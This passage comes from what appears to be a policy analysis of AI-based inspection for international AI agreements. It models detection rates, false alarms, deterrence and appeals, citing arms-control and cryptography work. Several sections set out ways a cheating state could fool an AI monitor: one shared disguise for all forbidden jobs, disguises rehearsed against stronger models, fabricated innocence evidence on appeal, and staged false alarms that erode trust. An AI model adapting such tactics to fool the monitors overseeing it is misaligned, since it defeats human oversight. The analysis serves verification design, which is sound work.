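The inspected state also has reason to object, because it would be agreeing to let an unknown model judge it, perhaps under a new government, on work that an earlier inspector had passed. The agreement would have to say that each job is judged by the rules that applied when it ran, and how both sides approve a new inspector.

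Later inspectors are likely to be most useful against planted instructions and strange text, which remain in the record and are hard to explain innocently. But if the cover story for job 412,007 is good enough that its wording fits real market research equally well, even a better inspector may have no grounds to call it a violation. The state might also have tested its disguise on a private model more capable than the agreed inspector, so the first new inspector may not detect it.

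### How long must the threat last?

A covert cheat weighs the expected cost of exposure against the gain, and will care less about exposure that may come years later. Let C be the cost of immediate exposure, h the chance that each yearly re-examination catches a violation that earlier ones missed, and δ the weight that the state gives today to a cost one year away. Over T years, the expected cost is

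C × [hδ + h(1 − h)δ² + … + h(1 − h)^(T−1)δ^T].

Suppose h is 0.2 and δ is 0.9.

| Years of re-examination | Chance of discovery | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.18 C |
| 2 | 36% | 0.31 C |
| 5 | 67% | 0.52 C |
| 10 | 89% | 0.62 C |
| No limit | 100% | 0.64 C |

With these numbers, keeping records for ten years deters almost as well as keeping them forever. Five years gives about four-fifths of the full effect. A state that expects a different government to face the consequences would have a lower δ, and extra years would add even less.

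The calculation also assumes that other states can still punish the violation when they find it. If cheating would give a state a decisive lead within two years, only detection within those two years counts, however long the agreement requires the state to keep its records. Cankaya acknowledges in a footnote that deterrence works only if the consequences come in time. The parties would do better to re-examine records whenever a stronger inspector becomes available, perhaps several times a year, than to promise a thorough review in ten years.

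For some violations, detection even a few months late is too late. If an influence campaign changes an election, the winner will already be in office when a better model recognises the posts. A forbidden training run leaves a file of weights that the state can copy and hide. Late detection is more useful when a violation must continue for years to pay off, as with a research programme that needs a long series of forbidden experiments. If an inspector recognises the violation in the second year from the first year's records, other states can still stop the programme before it succeeds.

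## How reliable must an AI inspector be?

An agreement needs an AI inspector that catches violations often enough to deter cheating, or to expose it in time. It may not need one that a determined state could never fool, which nobody has built.

Let f be the share of jobs that break the rules, m the share of forbidden records that the inspector misses, and n the number of records in the sample. A record drawn at random triggers a correct alarm with probability f(1 − m), since the record has to be forbidden and the inspector has to recognise it. The chance that at least one of the n records does so is

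1 − (1 − f(1 − m))ⁿ.

In the data centre with a million jobs a month, f is 0.001 and n is 3,000.

| Miss rate | Chance of detection in one month | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 3,000 |
| 10% | 93% | 3,300 |
| 50% | 78% | 6,000 |
| 90% | 26% | 30,000 |
| 99% | 3% | 300,000 |

An inspector that misses one forbidden record in ten is almost as useful as a perfect one, because the sample contains three such records on average and a single alarm is enough. Even an inspector that misses half of them would expose the state in most months. Detection becomes unlikely only at very high miss rates. However, adaptive attacks have already beaten several defences about 90 percent of the time, and a state that can rehearse its attacks might do better. The inspecting party could compensate by reading more records, but at a miss rate of 99 percent it would have to read almost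 a third of everything the data centre did.

### One disguise for a thousand jobs

The formula treats misses as independent. A state would more likely use one cover story for every forbidden job, so the inspector might miss all of them or none.

Suppose a disguise works either on every job or on none, with a 90 percent chance of working. The average miss rate is 90 percent, as in the fourth row of the table. If the misses were independent, the chance of detection would grow from 26 percent in one month to 97 percent over a year. With the shared disguise, the chance of detection cannot exceed 10 percent however many records the inspector reads, and rehearsal pushes it towards zero.

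The parties need to know the inspector's miss rate for the best disguise a state could find, not its average over many disguises. Testers can show that this worst-case rate is high by finding a disguise that works. If they find none, the rate may be low, or the state may be better than the testers at finding disguises.

### Three false alarms a month

Suppose the inspector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent records. A monthly sample of 3,000 records would then produce about three false alarms, and 95 percent of the months in which the inspected party complied would have at least one. If the inspector also missed 99 percent of violating records, it would raise a correct alarm about once every 33 months, after roughly a hundred false ones.

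To limit false alarms against an honest state to one a year, the inspector must flag no more than one innocent record in 36,000. Limiting them to one a decade would require a rate of one in 360,000. To be 95 percent confident that the inspector meets this stricter rate, the parties would need to test it on about 1.1 million innocent records without a single false alarm.

The parties could also count alarms instead of acting on each one. An honest data centre would average three a month, while one that cheated against an inspector with a 10 percent miss rate would average 5.7. If the parties acted only on seven or more alarms in a month, they would wrongly accuse an honest state in about 3 percent of months but catch a cheat in only 35 percent. Over a year, the honest data centre would average 36 alarms and the cheating one 68. That gap is too large to be chance, but by then the violation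 might have succeeded.

Counting alarms works only if the parties know how many an honest data centre produces. A state that planned to cheat could run unusual but innocent jobs during the trial period to make the normal level look higher than it is.

### A cheat who fears exposure

Cryptography has an exact version of the idea that imperfect detection can still deter. Before 2007, designers of secure protocols mostly considered two kinds of opponent, one who follows the rules but tries to learn too much and one who will do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell added a third kind between these two, the covert adversary. They had companies and diplomats in mind, among others.

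A protocol in their model has a deterrence factor ε if it catches successful cheating with probability at least ε. In their basic example, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a program, and the other picks one at random to unscramble and check. If the first party rigs one copy, it has a 50 percent chance of being caught. With ten copies, that chance can rise to 90 percent.

This ε holds for every strategy a cheat could use, whereas a miss rate measured in tests covers only the strategies the testers tried. Aumann and Lindell considered a simpler definition that relied on the honest parties to notice suspicious messages. They rejected it partly because a cheat who knew how the honest parties looked for such messages might evade detection. An AI inspector relies on this same kind of detection.

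Under Cankaya's condition for deterrence, the probability of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. This assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even if caught. The penalty must therefore exceed about 1.05 times the gain if the chance of detection is 95 percent, and about 34 times the gain if it is 3 percent.

Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, give a version in which exposure also cancels the gain. Let U_c be the value to the cheat of cheating successfully, U_h the value of honesty, and U_f the value of a failed attempt. Honesty pays best if

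ε > (U_c − U_h) / (U_c − U_f).

If a violator who is caught also loses the gain from the violation, the additional penalty only has to exceed 0.05 times that gain at a 95 percent chance of detection, but about 33 times at 3 percent. Cancelling the gain therefore greatly reduces the penalty needed when detection is likely, but hardly changes it when detection is rare. Cancelling it may also be impossible, since a state can promise to delete a forbidden model and keep a copy.

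Other states also have to impose the penalty. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, recall that the Soviet Union violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and violated SALT II with a new missile and encrypted test data. Neither agreement collapsed, and the two superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty before they settled the violations in 1989. If a cheat expects other states to act on only one detection in four, and the chance of detection is 95 percent, the penalty must exceed 4.2 times the gain to deter cheating. It would need to exceed only 1.05 times the gain if the cheat expected them to act on every detection.

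Egel and Vaynman see a reason for this leniency beyond weakness. Withdrawing from an agreement punishes the cheat but also deprives everyone else of its benefits, including the information it provides. They favour penalties within the agreement, such as the "snapback" sanctions of the Iran nuclear deal, which the other parties could restore without leaving it. A government is more likely to carry out a threat if doing so harms its own interests less, so a moderate penalty may deter better than a severe one that nobody expects it to impose.

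### Deceit or malfunction?

A government that wants to punish an apparent violation has to show that it was a real one. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls this the attribution problem. It proposes that the parties agree in advance on a procedure that requires more and more disclosure until they can attribute an anomaly to error or malice, but it leaves the details of the procedure open.

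Cryptographers avoid much of this problem by designing protocols that practically never accuse an honest party. Aumann and Lindell require this because a cheat could otherwise blame any detection on "a protocol anomaly". They note that a cheat could also blame a computer crash, but a party that saves its data to disk before each step can restart and continue, so an irreversible crash at the critical moment would look highly suspicious. A treaty could similarly require backups of every committed record.

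Even a party that is certain of a violation may be unable to convince others, since it could have invented the evidence. Asharov and Orlandi designed a protocol that gives the victim a certificate based on the cheater's own digital signatures. Anyone can check the certificate, it doesn't reveal the victim's private data, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. The cheater has to supply signed answers to every possible question without learning which answer the other side will open, so it can't escape by quitting when it sees a question that would expose it.

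Signed commitments could do something similar in an inspection, by proving which fingerprints a state had agreed to match. They can't prove that job 412,007 was disguised election propaganda. To judge that, another government would have to trust the inspector or read the record, which the agreement keeps confidential.

For the open-source auditor that runs in an enclave, the developers propose an appeals process for such cases. They reason that if an alarm is false, evidence of innocence must exist somewhere. The accused party gets a fixed time to supply more context or to suggest a similar question whose answer would clear it. The model considers the appeal inside the enclave, under instructions both sides have signed, so neither side can use the appeal to extract secrets or widen the inquiry. The public ledger of rejections and appeals also briefly records why an appeal succeeded, for example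 because a misspelled name was corrected. The developers argue that this process lets the parties accept a more sensitive inspector.

The process works less well against a state that can manufacture evidence of innocence. The official behind job 412,007 could fabricate a research brief and a budget for the supposed market research. If half of all correct alarms were overturned on appeal, the effective miss rate would rise from 10 to 55 percent, and the monthly chance of detection would fall from 93 to 74 percent. An honest state might fail to clear itself if the only evidence of its innocence was a military secret it would not load into the machine.

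A cheating party could also cause false alarms on purpose. It could run harmless jobs that look suspicious, win the appeals, and build a public record that makes the inspector look unreliable. A later correct alarm would then look like another mistake, and the inspecting party would come under pressure to make the inspector less sensitive. The ledger doesn't expose this tactic, because it reveals only parties that keep losing appeals. One remedy would be to let human inspectors read a few extra records at any site with unusually many alarms, even if the site wins its appeals.

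### Large enough and soon enough

Arms controllers have long accepted that inspectors will miss some violations. The American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. The IAEA has a similar aim, which *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes as timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. For separated plutonium, the agency aims to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms within one month.

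An AI agreement would need equivalent figures. If 100 forbidden jobs a month were enough to matter, an inspector that sampled 3,000 records a month and had a 10 percent miss rate would take about eleven months to reach a 95 percent chance of detection. If it sampled 9,000 a month, it would take less than four. Both estimates again assume that misses are independent.

However, the number of jobs may be a poor measure of significance. The answer to one question about weapon design might be far more valuable than a thousand propaganda posts. The sample would have only a 0.3 percent chance of including that one job, so even with a perfect inspector the penalty would have to exceed 333 times the gain. Cankaya asks what scale of evasion would matter, and whether a cheat would need several covert training runs to defeat an agreement to slow AI development. Nobody can say how reliable an inspector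 must be until such questions are answered.

Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, advise against designing verification around the worst case. Governments can't dismiss worst cases when a technology is dangerous enough, and uncertainty about a rival's capabilities encourages them to plan for them. Good verification reduces that uncertainty. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the benefit of verification as greater confidence that others are upholding their commitments.

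A "compliant" verdict should give a government confidence that its rival is complying only if the inspector would probably have caught a violation. Suppose the government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival is cheating, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore. After one "compliant" month from an inspector with a 10 percent miss rate, it should lower its estimate to about 1.1 percent. If the miss rate is 99 percent, it should lower its estimate only to about 9.9 percent. Similarly, American intelligence agencies knew before the 2003 Iraq war that Iraq had hidden weapons programmes well in the past, so the lack of evidence for current ones did little to reassure them.

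### The danger of being watched

Even if imperfect inspection can be good enough, states seldom agree to it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is what inspection reveals. In their model, the inspecting state must be likely enough to notice cheating, but its access must not give it such a large military advantage that it would rather attack or rearm than keep the deal.

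The requirement on detection, if the discount that states apply to future benefits is left out, is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side notices an unsuccessful attempt, and k is the cost of trying. G is how much more the cheater would get from succeeding than from being punished, and S is the total benefit of the deal to both sides. If k is negligible and G is ten times S, a λ of 5 percent requires a τ of at least 47 percent. If λ rises to 8 percent, τ has to be at least 78 percent. So if AI raises λ by speeding up weapons research, inspectors will need to be more reliable.

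The same access might satisfy one requirement and violate the other. After the Gulf War, the office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Inspectors had to see both to be sure the programmes had ended, but the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at such sites. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq had none and had suspended its programmes by 1996. An agreement that treats a refusal to open records as proof of a violation could lead to the same mistake.

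States have accepted imperfect detection in exchange for less intrusive inspections. During the INF talks, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it couldn't give Soviet inspectors the same rights. The final treaty allowed much narrower access. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, but judged that they would still see enough.

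Coe and Vaynman conclude that if transparency didn't conflict with security, a deal would always be possible, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. They suggest that a third party could in principle avoid the conflict by reporting only whether a state complied. An AI inspector is meant to do the same. But both sides have to trust the third party, and the United States reportedly used the UN inspectors in Iraq to spy. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) adds that technologies such as AI can make an agreement harder to reach if they improve espionage along with monitoring.

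In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors can miss violations but never raise false alarms. They say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state may face punishment even if it complies.

### If one miss could be decisive

All these calculations assume the gain from cheating is limited. If a lead in AI brought lasting dominance, a possibility Daley raises, no later penalty could outweigh the gain, because the winner could prevent the others from imposing it. A 5 percent chance of missing such a violation might then be too high, and arms-control standards based on responding in time would provide little assurance.

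In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would leave both states better off even if one could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and the other could respond only slowly, provided that monitoring was good enough and gave away no military advantage. This is because, without the deal, the first state would build the weapon anyway and its rival would respond just as slowly. An imperfect agreement should therefore be compared with having no agreement rather than with safety.

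But at the extreme, this reply depends on nearly perfect monitoring, and an AI inspector that a state can fool doesn't provide that. An honest state could also end up worse off under an agreement if it slowed its research while its rival secretly continued. The danger is greatest if a breakthrough takes only a few experiments. If it takes a year of work on tens of thousands of chips, a cheating state has to deceive the inspector many times and hide the chip purchases, the power use and the staff.

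### What whistleblowers and spies add

Sources of detection that fail for different reasons can make up for a weak inspector. If their failures are independent, with yearly chances of detection d₁, d₂ and d₃, the combined chance is

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃).

Suppose whistleblowers have a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation within a year and foreign intelligence has a 20 percent chance. Together they have a 44 percent chance, which is enough to deter a cheat if the penalty exceeds about 2.3 times the gain. Adding an inspector with a 90 percent chance of detecting the violation would raise the total to 94 percent, while adding one with a 1 percent chance would raise it only to 45 percent.

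The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of 100 people who know has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Such reports can also depend on luck. Inspectors learned the extent of Iraq's biological weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in a family quarrel.

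A tip can make the AI inspector more useful. Suppose an informant says the forbidden jobs are among 10,000 run by one department. If all 1,000 are there, a sample of 3,000 from that department would contain about 300 of them instead of three. Even if the inspector missed 99 percent of the forbidden jobs it checked, its chance of catching at least one would rise from 3 to 95 percent, as long as the misses were independent. If one disguise fooled the inspector every time, the tip would help only if the agreement also let people read some of the records.
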